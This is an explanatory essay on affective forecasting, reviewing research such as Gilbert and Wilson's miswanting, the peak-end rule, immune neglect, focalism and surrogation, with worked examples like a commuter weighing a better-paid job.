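# How people misjudge what will satisfy them

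## Wants, needs and the feelings people expect

People decide where to live, whom to marry and what to buy partly by guessing how each outcome will make them feel. Psychologists call these guesses affective forecasts, and since the 1990s they have run many studies comparing them with how the same people, or others in the same position, feel after the event. The forecasts are often wrong. People also misread what they feel at the moment of choosing, and some spend years pursuing a goal that brings them little satisfaction once they reach it. Social psychologists, economists and motivation researchers have all studied the problem, using different terms.

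Adam Smith described this kind of misjudgment long before researchers studied it. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), a poor man's son admires the rich, finds his father's cottage too small, and imagines how content he would be with a palace, a carriage and many servants. In his first year of striving for them, he endures more fatigue and anxiety than he would have suffered in a lifetime without them. He gets what he wanted, but it does not satisfy him, and in old age he concludes that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility". Smith thought the delusion was useful to everyone else because it keeps people industrious.

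### Wants, preferences and needs

A want is a pull towards something. *Miswanting* (Gilbert and Wilson, 2000) goes further and defines wanting as a prediction that we will like something, where liking depends on how the thing makes us feel. Predictions can be false, so on this definition wants can be false too. Gilbert and Wilson call this mistake miswanting, whether it means wanting something that will not satisfy us or not wanting something that would. In one of their examples, a diner receives exactly the cheeseburger he ordered and finds he has no interest in eating it.

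The definition doesn't fit every case. An addict can feel a strong pull towards a drug while expecting no pleasure from it, and wanting and liking can differ in less dramatic cases too. The definition works well enough for choices between jobs, flats or holidays.

A preference is a ranking of options, so a person can prefer one dentist to another without wanting to see either. Economists usually infer preferences from choices, which show how a person ranks the options but not why.

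Needs differ from wants because a person can have a need without wanting what would meet it. Deci and Ryan (2000), in *The “What” and “Why” of Goal Pursuits*, set out self-determination theory, the account of needs that psychologists now cite most often. They define needs as innate psychological "nutriments" that people require to grow and stay well, and they name three. Autonomy is the sense that one's actions are one's own and fit with one's other values; Deci and Ryan insist that it does not mean independence or individualism. Competence is the ability to deal effectively with one's surroundings. Relatedness is caring for others and having them care in return.

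Deci and Ryan count something as a need if people do well when they have it and badly when they don't, whether or not they say they value it. Power and the acquisition of possessions fail this test because plenty of people are healthy with little of either, although the psychologist Henry Murray included both in his 1938 list of needs. Deci and Ryan also assert that nobody develops healthily while any one of their three needs is neglected. This sweeping claim is hard to refute, because a defender who meets a contented hermit can always reply that the hermit is not really thriving. Studies that follow people for years after they reach their goals are a better test than argument.

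The theory also implies that the strength of a want is a poor guide to the need behind it. A starving person thinks about food and looks for it, but Deci and Ryan argue that someone short of autonomy may settle on a substitute. For example, a woman whose family's regard depended on her behaviour may come to control her eating rigidly, which does not give her the autonomy she lacks. They also interpret an unusually strong desire to be in charge as a sign of past frustration. A need that is being met may produce no want at all. A man who plays the piano in the evening wants to play the piece and isn't trying to feel competent, yet he would not enjoy it if someone forced him to play or if he could not manage the notes.

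### Four meanings of utility

Utility, economists' general word for the value of an outcome, has changed its meaning. Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used it to mean pleasure and pain. Modern economists use it to mean the weight an outcome carries in a decision, which they infer from people's choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham*, illustrate the difference with a man who has profound amnesia and owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him a painful shock whenever he takes out the toast. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. His choices therefore show no difference in utility between the toasters, even though one of them hurts him.

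Four terms come out of that paper:

- decision utility, the value an option has for a person as their choosing shows it;
- predicted utility, the satisfaction the person expects from the option;
- experienced utility, the satisfaction it gives while they live through it;
- remembered utility, the satisfaction they later recall having had.

Kahneman and colleagues at first count remembered utility as a kind of experienced utility, and call the feeling of a single moment instant utility. Later writers mostly use "experienced utility" only for what a person feels during the experience. According to Hsee and Zhang (2004), economists and decision theorists have traditionally assumed that a choice reveals what is best for the chooser, given what the chooser knows. This amounts to assuming that the four kinds of utility never differ much.

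To say that somebody chose badly by this standard, one needs a way to add up the moments of an episode. Write u(t) for the feeling at time t, with zero for neutral. Kahneman and colleagues start from three conditions: adding a neutral stretch changes nothing; improving the feeling at any moment never makes the whole worse; and replacing one part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better. They prove that anyone who accepts these (and some technical assumptions) must rank episodes by

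total utility = ∫ v(u(t)) dt,

where v is a function that never decreases and turns ratings into values, in case a pain rated 8 is more than twice as bad as a pain rated 4. On this rule duration counts, and the order of good and bad moments does not, except where the order alters the feelings themselves. It also follows that adding more pain can never improve an episode.

### Pain as people remember it

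People readily break that last rule. In an experiment by Kahneman and others, described in the 1997 paper, 32 participants held one hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds, while the experimenter secretly let the water warm by one degree. Participants then had to choose which trial to repeat, and 69 per cent chose the long one.

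Their pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 14, suggest why. For 21 of the participants, the pain eased clearly in the extra half-minute, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4, and 17 of them chose the long trial. Only five of the eleven who felt no real easing chose it. Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge a past episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments. If 8.5 was the worst moment, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one (8.5 + 4.4) / 2 = 6.45, so people should remember the long trial as less painful even though it contained more pain. Most participants correctly identified the longer trial. They also pulled their hands out as soon as they could, so a taste for endurance does not explain the result.

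The same pattern appeared among patients at a Toronto hospital who rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and evaluated the whole procedure afterwards. Their later evaluations correlated .67 with the average of peak and end discomfort, but only .03 with duration, which varied widely around a mean of 23 minutes. In a randomised trial with 682 patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute for half of them. This group remembered the procedure as less bad, even though the extra minute was uncomfortable, because for many it was milder than what came before.

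These episodes were all short, the people in them were passive, and none mixed pleasure with pain. Kahneman and colleagues call the findings illustrative for that reason. The experiments establish that remembered utility can differ from experienced utility, and that when it does, people choose by remembered utility. The experiments do not show whether people also remember a marriage or a career by its peak and its end.

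### Measuring satisfaction

Researchers usually measure satisfaction in one of three ways. They can ask people how they feel in the moment, by having them move a dial during a film or by sending prompts at odd times of day. They can ask people to look back on an episode. The day reconstruction method is a careful version of this, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and rate how they felt in each. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) considered it as a possible basis for economic appraisal. Or researchers can ask people how satisfied they are with life as a whole. Wilson and Gilbert (2003), in *Affective Forecasting*, note that most forecasting studies use simple self-report scales, often a single question about how happy people are "in general these days", and that the results agree reasonably well with those from longer questionnaires.

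The colonoscopy study provides evidence against the objection that feelings are private and ratings of them are meaningless. An observer in the room made the minute-by-minute ratings for 53 patients. These ratings predicted the patients' own later evaluations (a correlation of .71) about as well as other patients' own ratings had predicted theirs.

The three measures can still give different results because they measure different things. An average of momentary ratings gives every hour the same weight. Ratings made looking back are influenced by the peak, the end and the person's beliefs about what such episodes are generally like. When people judge their whole lives, they tend to compare them with their neighbours' lives or their own earlier hopes. For example, according to *Why don't we learn from poor choices* (Schwarz and Xu, 2011), income is only modestly related to well-being, and more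 weakly to how people feel than to how they evaluate their lives. Somebody whose pay rises may therefore rate their life more highly but feel much the same from day to day.

*Back to Kahneman*, a 2024 critique, argues that adding up moments makes sense only if the ratings capture everything relevant in each moment and the episode is independent of those around it. Episodes that meet both conditions may be hard to find. The 1997 paper had tried to address part of this problem. A strenuous afternoon walk is worth less to someone who played tennis all morning, but that should already affect how the walk feels, and so its rating. This reasoning works for tiredness but less well for something like a job, whose worth to a person depends on what else is going on in their life and what they think the job is for.

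### A better-paid job with a long commute

Suppose that Ines works fifteen minutes from home and rates an ordinary weekday 6 out of 10. Another firm offers her a fifth more pay and a seventy-minute drive each way. She predicts that six months into the new job an ordinary weekday will rate 8, and she accepts. Six months later, prompts on her phone give an average of 5.5. Her forecast error is the forecast minus the feeling she later reports on the same scale:

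8 − 5.5 = +2.5.

Ines expected to gain two points and has lost half a point. If the later average had been 7, she would still have made an error of +1, but moving would have been the right choice. A wrong forecast leads to a wrong decision only when it puts the options in the wrong order. The size of the error also depends on what is measured. If Ines had forecast her satisfaction with life as a whole at 7.5 and later reported 7, the error for the same move would have been only half a point.

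Her choice could have gone wrong in five places, starting with her judgment of how she feels now. If she quarrelled with her manager on the morning of the offer, she may mistake a passing mood for a settled dislike of the job, in which case the 6 should have been a 7.

Then she has to picture the new life, and she may imagine the office and an open road in June but not a traffic jam in February. Gilbert and Wilson point out that people asked about a future event tend to imagine one version of it and make little allowance for others. In their example, a man dreads a party because he has pictured a harpist and waiters in black tie. His wife drags him along, and the party turns out to have cheap beer and hula hoops, which he loves.

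Even with the right picture, she has to predict her own reaction to it. Gilbert and Wilson cite an experiment by Daniel Read and George Loewenstein in which people chose in advance the snacks they would eat on three successive Mondays. Many included a second favourite for the sake of variety, and were disappointed when its Monday came. They knew perfectly well what tortilla chips taste like. What they had wrong was a theory about themselves, namely how quickly they would tire of a favourite they ate once a week. Ines may likewise expect to get used to the traffic and never to get used to the money. (The error that researchers report most often here is the impact bias, which is overestimating how strongly or how long an event will affect one's feelings.)

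Ines also has to act on her prediction, which people do not always do. Christopher Hsee and Reid Hastie treat this as a separate failure in a review summarised in MindBlog's *Why don't we choose what makes us happy* (2006). Ines might expect to be happier where she is but take the new job anyway, because a higher salary is easy to defend to her parents. Her decision utility would then differ from her predicted utility, and better forecasting would not help.

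Memory comes last, and she ought to learn from it. Schwarz and Xu have data on a case close to hers. They asked students how strongly they would feel various positive emotions while driving a BMW, a Honda Accord or a Ford Escort. They asked university staff who owned cars how they usually feel while driving. They asked other staff how they had felt on that morning's commute, and only afterwards asked about the make of the car. Another group, recruited online, described the last time they drove purely for fun. The drivers' figures are estimates for cars of each value, and the scale runs from 0 to 6.

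| Question | BMW | Accord | Escort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' predictions | 4.53 | 3.10 | 1.91 |
| Staff, how they usually feel | 4.99 | 4.21 | 3.38 |
| Staff, the latest commute | 2.67 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Online group, driving for fun | 4.83 | 4.46 | 3.97 |

The feelings people predict and those they say they "usually" have rise steeply with the price of the car. Feelings on the actual commute rise only slightly, and the slope is not statistically distinguishable from zero. With 78 drivers in that group, the study could have missed a modest effect, but an online sample also showed no benefit from a more expensive car. People in that sample did feel better driving to something enjoyable than driving to work (3.08 versus 2.11).

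Schwarz and Xu's explanation is that feelings fade quickly and leave little in memory. While driving, owners think about the children in the back seat or the day ahead. But when asked how driving usually feels, they think about the car and work out an answer from their beliefs about cars, as the students did. Their memory therefore matches their prediction, and they conclude that the prediction was right. If a friend asks Ines how her new job is going, she may likewise think of the salary and say it is going well.

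Ines may also forget what she predicted. *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings* reports experiments in which people failed to recall their earlier forecasts accurately, and argues that this failure helps forecasting errors persist. If Ines comes to believe she had expected a 6 all along, she will hardly notice her mistake when a weekday turns out to be a 5.5.

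## Experiments that compare expected with actual feelings

Since people misremember what they predicted, researchers have them write the prediction down before the event. In the standard design, participants rate how happy they expect to be at a set time after something happens, such as two months after a break-up. When that time comes, they rate how happy they are on the same scale. The difference between the two ratings is the forecast error.

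Researchers can compare a forecast with the later feelings of the forecaster or with those of another person. If they follow the same people from forecast to outcome, they avoid the problem of differences between groups. But they have to wait for the event, some participants drop out, and making a forecast may influence the later rating. Researchers can instead compare forecasters with people who have already experienced the event. This suits rare events and, according to Walsh and Ayton (2009) in *My Imagination vs. Your Feelings*, also avoids the risk that experiencing something changes how a person uses the rating scale. However, the two groups may have differed from the start.

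### Break-ups, tenure and a lost election

Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) used both designs in the six studies of *Immune Neglect*. They suspected that people are fairly good at predicting whether an event will feel good or bad, but worse at predicting how long the feeling will last. They called the tendency to expect feelings to last too long the durability bias, which later writers treated as part of the impact bias.

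In the first study, 532 psychology students at the University of Texas at Austin rated how happy they were "these days" on a scale from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through the break-up of a close relationship also predicted how happy they would be two months after one. They expected their average rating to fall from 5.27 to 3.89. The 36 students whose relationship had ended in the past two months averaged 5.42.

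The second study concerned tenure, the permanent post that American universities grant or refuse their junior professors after some years. Gilbert and colleagues wrote to people who had come up for tenure in the university's College of Liberal Arts between 1984 and 1994, and to assistant professors who had not yet come up for it. They received complete answers from 33 of these assistant professors (the forecasters), 47 people who had won tenure and 20 who had not. The forecasters expected the decision to make a difference of about two and a half points over the first five years. The actual difference between people who had won and lost in the past five years was about half a point. For years six to ten, the forecasters expected a difference of 0.68 points and the actual difference was 0.59, so their long-run forecast was about right.

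In the third study the same people made the forecast and lived with the outcome. An experimenter stopped 57 voters as they left a polling station on the Austin campus during the 1994 election for governor of Texas, in which George W. Bush beat Ann Richards. A month later she reached 25 of them by telephone and, without mentioning the earlier survey, asked how happy they were. (The paper's table counts 15 Richards supporters among the 25 and its text counts ten. The table fits better with the original sample, in which 39 of the 57 voters backed Richards.)

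| Event | Forecast | Later rating | Error | Who gave the later rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-up, two months on | 3.89 | 5.42 | −1.53 | other students |
| Tenure refused, first five years | 3.42 | 4.71 | −1.29 | other academics |
| Own candidate lost, a month on | 4.07 | 5.33 | −1.26 | the same voters |
| New relationship, about six months on | 5.79 | 5.91 | −0.12 | other students |
| Tenure granted, first five years | 5.90 | 5.24 | +0.66 | other academics |
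| Own candidate won, a month on | 4.90 | 4.40 | +0.50 | the same voters |

A negative error means that people felt better than forecast. The errors are large and consistent for bad events, but smaller and varying in sign for good ones. Gilbert and colleagues pooled the three studies and put the average correlation measuring the bias at about .4 for bad events and between .02 and .12 for good ones.

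The break-up and tenure studies compared one group's forecasts with a different group's feelings, which Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge could have distorted the results. Students who had never had a break-up may have been the ones who would take it hardest, and so clung to their partners or avoided relationships. The assistant professors who most dreaded failure may have worked hardest to avoid it, so those who failed may have been the ones who minded less. Some students who had been through a break-up had presumably ended the relationship themselves, while forecasters may have imagined being left.

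There are further reasons to doubt the paper's findings. Of the 194 students who imagined a break-up, 128 had no partner, though their forecasts were similar to those of the other 66. Of the 338 students who had been through a break-up, 132 were in a close relationship again when they answered. The average rating for people refused tenure in the past five years comes from only seven people, whose ratings varied widely. That is too few to establish that being refused tenure does little harm, though the gap between their average and the forecast was still larger than chance would easily explain.

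The election study avoids the problem of unlike groups, and its error for the losing side is about as large. But more than half the voters never gave a second rating. In all three studies, the forecasters were thinking about the event, while the people rating their later happiness usually were not. Critics have since blamed this difference, which came from the wording of the questions, for much of the error.

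### Explaining bad news away

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible reasons for the durability bias. People may picture the wrong event, or hold false theories about what makes them happy. They may exaggerate on purpose, like a student who gets herself to stay home and study by telling herself that failing algebra means a life of poverty. They may imagine the first shock and then allow too little for the passage of time. They may forget that other things will happen too. Finally, people recover from bad news partly by finding excuses, blaming others and deciding they never wanted the thing anyway. Gilbert and colleagues call these habits the psychological immune system and argue that people leave them out of their forecasts, an error they call immune neglect.

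Before the election, Richards voters rated Bush's likely quality as governor at 2.93 out of 7 and expected to rate him the same a month after the election if he won. A month after he won, they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

To test this properly, Gilbert and colleagues staged two versions of bad events in the laboratory, one easy to explain away and one hard. People should forecast a milder reaction to the easy version if they foresee their own excuses. Otherwise, they should forecast the same reaction to both but then feel less bad after the easy one. The other five reasons could also make forecasts too gloomy, but they would not obviously produce that pattern.

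In the first of these experiments, 70 students read three personality profiles, one ordinary, one good and one extraordinary. Some predicted how they would feel five minutes after learning that they were the ordinary type. Others were actually told this, either by a computer program or by two experienced clinicians who had agreed on it. Among students with a high opinion of themselves, those who heard it from the computer were happier afterwards (5.31 out of 7) than those who heard it from the clinicians (3.80). The students making predictions did not expect this difference, and if anything thought they would feel worse after the computer's verdict. Two of these four groups had only five people, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself.

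The next experiment used a newspaper story about a baby who suffocated in a collapsing playpen. In one version, the parents had bought a recommended brand and the babysitter had left the room for two minutes. In the other, the playpen came from a garage sale, and the babysitter forgot the safety catch and watched soap operas for an hour. Women who read summaries expected their fear and worry to rise by 2.42 points on a nine-point scale after the first story and 2.21 after the second. Among women who read the full stories, fear and worry rose by 1.34 and 0.12 points. Gilbert and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that blaming somebody restores the feeling that the world is safe. But in the second story the baby was also severely brain-damaged, with two or three years to live, and his parents lived in a Mississippi trailer park, far from the Virginia students reading about him. Distance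 from the family, or the thought that the child would have died young anyway, could also have softened the reaction.

The last experiment is the best of the three because the same people predicted their feelings and later reported them. Women at the University of Texas applied for a small job that paid $25 by answering questions into a microphone. Half believed that a single business student would judge them on questions with little bearing on the work. The rest believed that three judges would hear their answers to clearly relevant questions and would reject an applicant only if all three independently found her unfit. Everyone was rejected. For the women who made forecasts, the table gives changes from their happiness on arrival, on a ten-point scale.

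| Decision | Forecast, at once | Felt, at once | Forecast, ten minutes on | Felt, ten minutes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, dubious questions | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Three judges, relevant questions | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |

The women forecast much the same feelings whether the decision was fair or unfair, but ten minutes after the rejection, those rejected unfairly felt better than those rejected fairly. Another group of women went through the same procedure without making forecasts, and their ratings were similar, so making forecasts had not distorted the result. The details fit the theory less well. Gilbert and colleagues expected all the women to feel equally bad at first and the unfairly rejected ones then to recover. Instead, neither the fairly nor the unfairly rejected women felt very bad at first, and the difference between them grew mainly because the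 fairly rejected women felt worse after ten minutes. Among the women who made no forecasts, the difference hardly grew. The experiment does support the idea that a rejection hurts less when it is easy to dismiss, and that people don't expect this.

The 1998 paper suggests that people may overlook something so useful because excuses work only when nobody looks at them closely. It also suggests that an excuse made in advance dulls the pleasure of success as well as the pain of failure, since an applicant who decides that such jobs are common has less to celebrate if she gets one. Another possible reason is that people tend to credit outside agents when they recover sooner than they expected (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005).

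### Everything else that happens that week

People sometimes overestimate how long a good event will please them, as Democrats did before Bill Clinton's re-election in 1996. Immune neglect concerns only bad events, so it doesn't explain this error. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, attribute it to a habit of thinking about one event and neglecting everything else that will shape one's feelings. For example, an assistant professor who imagines getting tenure doesn't think about an overdue chapter, a dinner party or a flat car battery.

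If this is right, reminding people of their other activities should moderate their forecasts. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 88 student football fans at two rival Virginia universities, a month or two before the teams played each other in 1995. About half first filled in what looked like a separate questionnaire, which asked how many hours they would spend on ten ordinary activities on a particular day soon after the match, and what they would be doing in each of its 24 hours. All the fans then predicted how happy they would be after a win and after a loss. Those who had filled in this diary expected the result to affect them less over the following three days, and expected to think about it less. The diary made no reliable difference to what they expected for the day of the match.

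Wilson and colleagues then measured what fans felt, because less extreme forecasts are not necessarily more accurate. Two years later, students rated their happiness on Mondays and Tuesdays after match weekends, and their ratings differed little between wins and losses. When some of them listed what had been on their minds that day, only three of 283 entries mentioned the match. These fans and matches were different from those in the forecasts.

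A third study followed 27 fans from two months before a match in 1996 to the day after it, which their team won. Fans who did not complete the diary had expected to be 1.43 points happier than usual on a nine-point scale, but were 0.14 points less happy. Those who completed it had expected to be 0.08 points happier, but were 0.54 points less happy. The diary group's average error was therefore about 60 per cent smaller (0.62 points against 1.57). With so few fans, the direct test of whether the diary reduced the error was only suggestive (p = .10). The diary group had also started out happier (7.46 against 6.71), so they had less room on the scale to predict a rise.

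Two further experiments examined how the diary works. It more likely reminds students how soon other things will take their attention than makes them expect the tedium of studying to cancel the joy of winning. Wilson and colleagues had students complete a diary containing either a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant activities or only neutral ones such as cooking, then imagine a fatal accident in space. Both diaries moderated the forecasts about equally, even though neutral activities can't cancel grief. A diary about a "typical" weekday, with no date, also worked, which makes it less plausible that participants guessed the purpose of the study and answered accordingly.

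### Sunshine and satisfaction

People can also neglect the rest of life when they compare two ways of living. Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, call this the focusing illusion, in which people judging a whole give too much weight to the part that has their attention. They surveyed 1,993 students at two Californian universities and two in the Midwest. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives from −5 to +5, and others rated how satisfied a student who shared their values and interests would be at one of the universities.

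Students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, differing by only 0.01 points after adjustment for their backgrounds. But Midwesterners expected Californians to be 0.57 points more satisfied than Midwesterners, and Californians expected a gap of 0.64 points. Both groups were right that Californians like their weather more. Californians were four points more satisfied with their winter weather than Midwesterners were with theirs. When Schkade and Kahneman controlled statistically for expected satisfaction with winter weather, the expected advantage in overall life satisfaction almost disappeared. The students seem to have greatly overestimated how much the weather affects satisfaction with life.

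This comparison also used different people, and none of them moved. The two regions' samples differed greatly in ethnic make-up, though white students gave nearly identical ratings (2.98 in California and 2.95 in the Midwest). The result shows little about what happens to a particular Ohioan who settles in Los Angeles, but it makes it hard to believe that the weather adds half a point to the average student's life satisfaction there.

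Schkade and Kahneman found a related pattern when they asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with the condition estimated that people with paraplegia are in a bad mood 43 per cent of the time and a good mood 32 per cent. Those who had a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 per cent for bad moods and 53 per cent for good ones. They have seen that person bored, gossiping or enjoying lunch, so they have more than the wheelchair to think about. Schkade and Kahneman conclude, as a rule of thumb, that people overestimate how much difference anything they focus on will make.

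### Picturing the wrong event

The California study also contains evidence that people imagine advantages a place does not have. Students in each region thought the other was more beautiful. Schkade and Kahneman suppose that the Midwesterners were thinking of beaches and the Sierra Nevada, and the Californians of green hills and forests. Both groups expected students to feel safer in the Midwest, but students in California were more satisfied with their safety. Both groups also expected students to find the culture in Los Angeles far more satisfying, but students there were no more satisfied with it than Midwestern students were with theirs, perhaps because students rarely visit a city's theatres, however many it has.

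Memory can also bias forecasts, because people tend to recall unusual examples of an event (Morewedge, Gilbert and Wilson, 2005, cited in Walsh and Ayton). Walsh and Ayton describe an experiment in which people were to receive a prize and then do a tedious task. Those who knew what the prize was predicted their feelings inaccurately, arguably because they imagined the prize but not the tedium.

People can mispredict their feelings about an event even when they imagine the event accurately. In the job experiment, the applicants knew exactly what rejection would involve and predicted their reaction only minutes before learning they had been rejected, yet they expected to feel much worse than they did.

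### When things go better than expected

People also underestimate how much they will enjoy some experiences, and the best-known example is talking to strangers. In *Mistakenly Seeking Solitude*, Epley and Schroeder (2014) asked commuters on trains and buses in the Chicago area to start a conversation with a stranger, sit alone or travel as they normally would. Those who talked reported the most pleasant journeys and said they were no less productive than the others. Separate groups of commuters, asked to imagine following the same instructions, expected to enjoy the journey more sitting alone than talking. Epley and Schroeder attribute the mistake partly to a belief that other passengers don't want to talk. People who believe this rarely test it. In a laboratory waiting room, people who were approached by a stranger enjoyed the conversation as much as those who had started one.

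Again, different people made the forecasts and had the conversations, and commuters willing to join such an experiment may be more sociable than average. They could also choose to talk to someone who looked friendly. But later experiments that recorded the same people's expectations and experiences had similar results. Kardas, Kumar and Epley (2022), in *Overly Shallow?*, found that strangers about to discuss personal questions expected to feel more awkward, and less happy and connected, than they did. Sandstrom, Boothby and Cooney (2022), in *Talking to Strangers*, had people play a game in which they approached strangers every day for a week. The players became less afraid of rejection and more confident in their ability to hold a conversation. This suggests that experience can correct the forecast if people are given a reason to talk to strangers.

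The Chicago commuters were wrong about which option would feel better, whereas the impact bias is a mistake about how strong a feeling will be. The commuters expected talking to be worse than sitting alone, but it was better. Students who imagined a break-up expected a large drop in happiness and would probably have had little or none.

Buechel, Zhang and Morewedge (2017), in *Impact Bias or Underestimation?*, explain more generally when people expect too much and when too little. They argue that the external features of an outcome, such as the size of a prize, the odds of winning it, how long an experience lasts and how far off an event is, affect people's forecasts more than they affect their actual feelings. Someone imagining a win has little feeling to go on and relies on the amount, while someone who has just won is absorbed in having won and notices the exact amount less.

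A made-up example shows what follows. Let s be the size of a prize in dollars, and suppose that people expect a win to lift their mood by 0.04s points, while it actually lifts it by 1.5 + 0.01s. The forecast error is then

0.04s − (1.5 + 0.01s) = 0.03s − 1.5,

which is zero at $50. Below that, people underestimate their pleasure: they expect 0.4 points from a $10 prize and get 1.6. Above it they overestimate, expecting 4 points from $100 and getting 2.5. For a feature that makes an outcome matter less as it grows, such as distance in time, the pattern runs the other way, and people make too much of near events and too little of distant ones.

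The experiments support this theory. Participants underestimated how pleased they would be to win a small prize they expected, and overestimated how pleased they would be to win a larger prize they didn't expect. They also underestimated how bad a short unpleasant film about a distant event would make them feel, and overestimated the effect of a long one about a near event. The theory would help explain why the early studies so often found exaggeration, since researchers chose to study tenure, elections and the end of a relationship because they are important events. It fits the train journeys less well. It predicts that people will underestimate the pleasure of a brief chat, because a chat is a minor event, but it doesn't explain why they expect the chat to be unpleasant.

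### Asking someone who has been there

The football diary is one remedy, but Wilson and colleagues warn that it may do little to improve forecasts about winning a lottery or becoming paralysed. Walsh and Ayton report that similar exercises have had limited effect on healthy people's predictions about life with an illness. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson (2005) had more success when they drew people's attention to how humans adapt.

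Another remedy does without imagination altogether. Gilbert calls it surrogation: a person takes somebody else's report of an experience as the forecast of their own. Gilbert (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested it with three co-authors in two experiments. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* gives the details. In the first, 33 female students each had a five-minute "speed date" with one of eight men. Before predicting how much she would enjoy it, a woman saw either the man's photograph and profile or another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed meeting him. After predicting, she saw the other item as well, so that all the women went into their dates with the same information. The other woman's report cut the average error by half. (Gilbert's abstract gives a sample of 25, which is what remains if the first woman to meet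 each man only supplied a report.)

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that they were told would be used to judge their personality. Half read full descriptions of three personality types, and the rest learned only how one other student had felt about being classed as the worst type. All the students were then told they were that type. Knowing the other student's reaction reduced the error in students' predictions of their own feelings by 63 per cent. After the speed dates, 75 per cent of the women thought that the profile and photograph would have given them a better forecast than another person's reaction, and 84 per cent preferred the profile and photograph for predicting a future date.

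These gains are large, but the experiments were small. In the first, the report may also have helped cause the enjoyment it predicted, because every woman had read it before she met the man. If people like a man more because someone else liked him, the two ratings will agree even when the women's tastes differ. In the second, everyone received the same verdict, so the experiment could show that a stranger's reaction corrects the general level of people's forecasts, but not that it helps them predict how their feelings would differ between verdicts. Gilbert goes well beyond these two cases when he says in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that another person's enjoyment is a better guide than anything one could know about the experience itself.

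Whether the method works depends on how much people's reactions differ. Suppose reactions to an event have variance σ² across people. If a person uses one stranger's report as a forecast, the average squared error is 2σ², because both people's reactions vary around the mean. If they use the average of n strangers' reports, it is σ²(1 + 1/n). If they imagine the event instead, and such forecasts are unrelated to how individuals will react, the average squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance of the forecasts and σ².

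The 1998 figures for break-ups give a typical error (the square root of these sums) of about 2.5 points for imagination, 1.6 for one stranger's report and 1.2 for the average of ten. If people had some insight into their own reactions, and their forecasts correlated .5 with what they later felt, imagination would still be off by 2.1. The seven academics who were refused tenure differed so much from one another that one stranger's report would be no better than imagination (about 2.8 points against 2.7), although the average of ten would reduce the error to 2.1. The calculation assumes that forecasters would react like the people who had been through the event, and comparisons between different people leave that uncertain.

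Gilbert believes that people usually react to experiences in much the same way. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) he guesses that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99 per cent. Even if he is right, people often want advice about two jobs or two flats, which sit so close together on such a list that a small difference in taste can reverse their order. Gilbert accepts that relying on another person's report fails where reactions vary widely, and that the other person's experience must be recent. Ines, the commuter with the better-paid offer, should therefore ask several people who already make the seventy-minute drive how they felt on the road this morning, not how they like the job in general. She can ask strangers too, since Eggleston, Wilson and colleagues report in *Predicting What We Will Like* (2015) that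 asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend.

In ordinary life, people rarely hear how an experience felt without also learning what it was. Walsh and Ayton tested how people use both kinds of information. They asked 591 people to predict how happy they would be after a year with kidney disease, on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read about dialysis, another learned only that ten patients with an unnamed condition rated their happiness at 6.5 on average, and a third received both. The patients' average raised the forecasts whether or not people also read about dialysis, which gives some independent support to Gilbert's result. But it had less influence on people who also read the description, and even people given only the average predicted they would be less happy than the patients.

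Four more studies tested why people discount such reports. People still discounted them when the disease was an invented one, piciloma, about which nobody could have preconceptions. They also did so when the number of patients was raised from ten to a thousand and when the scale was longer. People predicted that they would do better than the patients when they were given a low average, and worse when they were given a high one.

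Walsh and Ayton treat this as a mistake. They use the patients' average as the correct answer because none of their participants could try out the disease. Part of it may be reasonable, since someone who has been cheerful all her life has grounds for expecting to be a cheerful patient, and a group average doesn't account for her temperament. But people also gave extra weight to a paragraph about headaches and shivering even when they already knew how patients with those symptoms felt, which is harder to defend.

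## How large the error is when it is measured differently

Gilbert and colleagues judged forecasts by how far the average forecast was from the average feeling. Forecasts can be far off by this measure and still be useful. Suppose four students predict how upset they will be, from 0 to 10, if they fail an exam, and all four then fail.

| Student | Forecast | Felt | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 7 | +2 |
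| Ben | 7 | 5 | +2 |
| Carla | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| Dev | 4 | 2 | +2 |

All four expected to feel two points worse than they did. Their absolute accuracy, which is how close a forecast is to the later feeling, is therefore poor. Their relative accuracy, which is how well higher forecasts go with higher later feelings, is perfect (a correlation of 1), so a tutor who had read the forecasts would have known to call Ana first.

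Forecasts can also fail the other way round. If Ana had felt 4, Ben 6, Carla 7 and Dev 9, the average forecast would have matched the average feeling exactly, at 6.5, but the forecasts would have put the students in precisely the wrong order. A formula shows how the two kinds of accuracy combine. Write s for the standard deviation of the forecasts (a measure of how widely they vary), t for that of the feelings, and r for the correlation between them. The average squared error is then

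(mean forecast − mean feeling)² + (s − t)² + 2st(1 − r).

When a group is right on average, only the first term disappears.

In 2012, Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling measured both absolute and relative accuracy by reanalysing other researchers' raw data. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, the data came from 11 articles covering 16 studies and 1,074 participants. The reanalysis included only studies in which the same people forecast and later reported their feelings about the same event. People did badly on absolute accuracy and better on relative accuracy. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2012) reports an average correlation of .28 between forecast and feeling.

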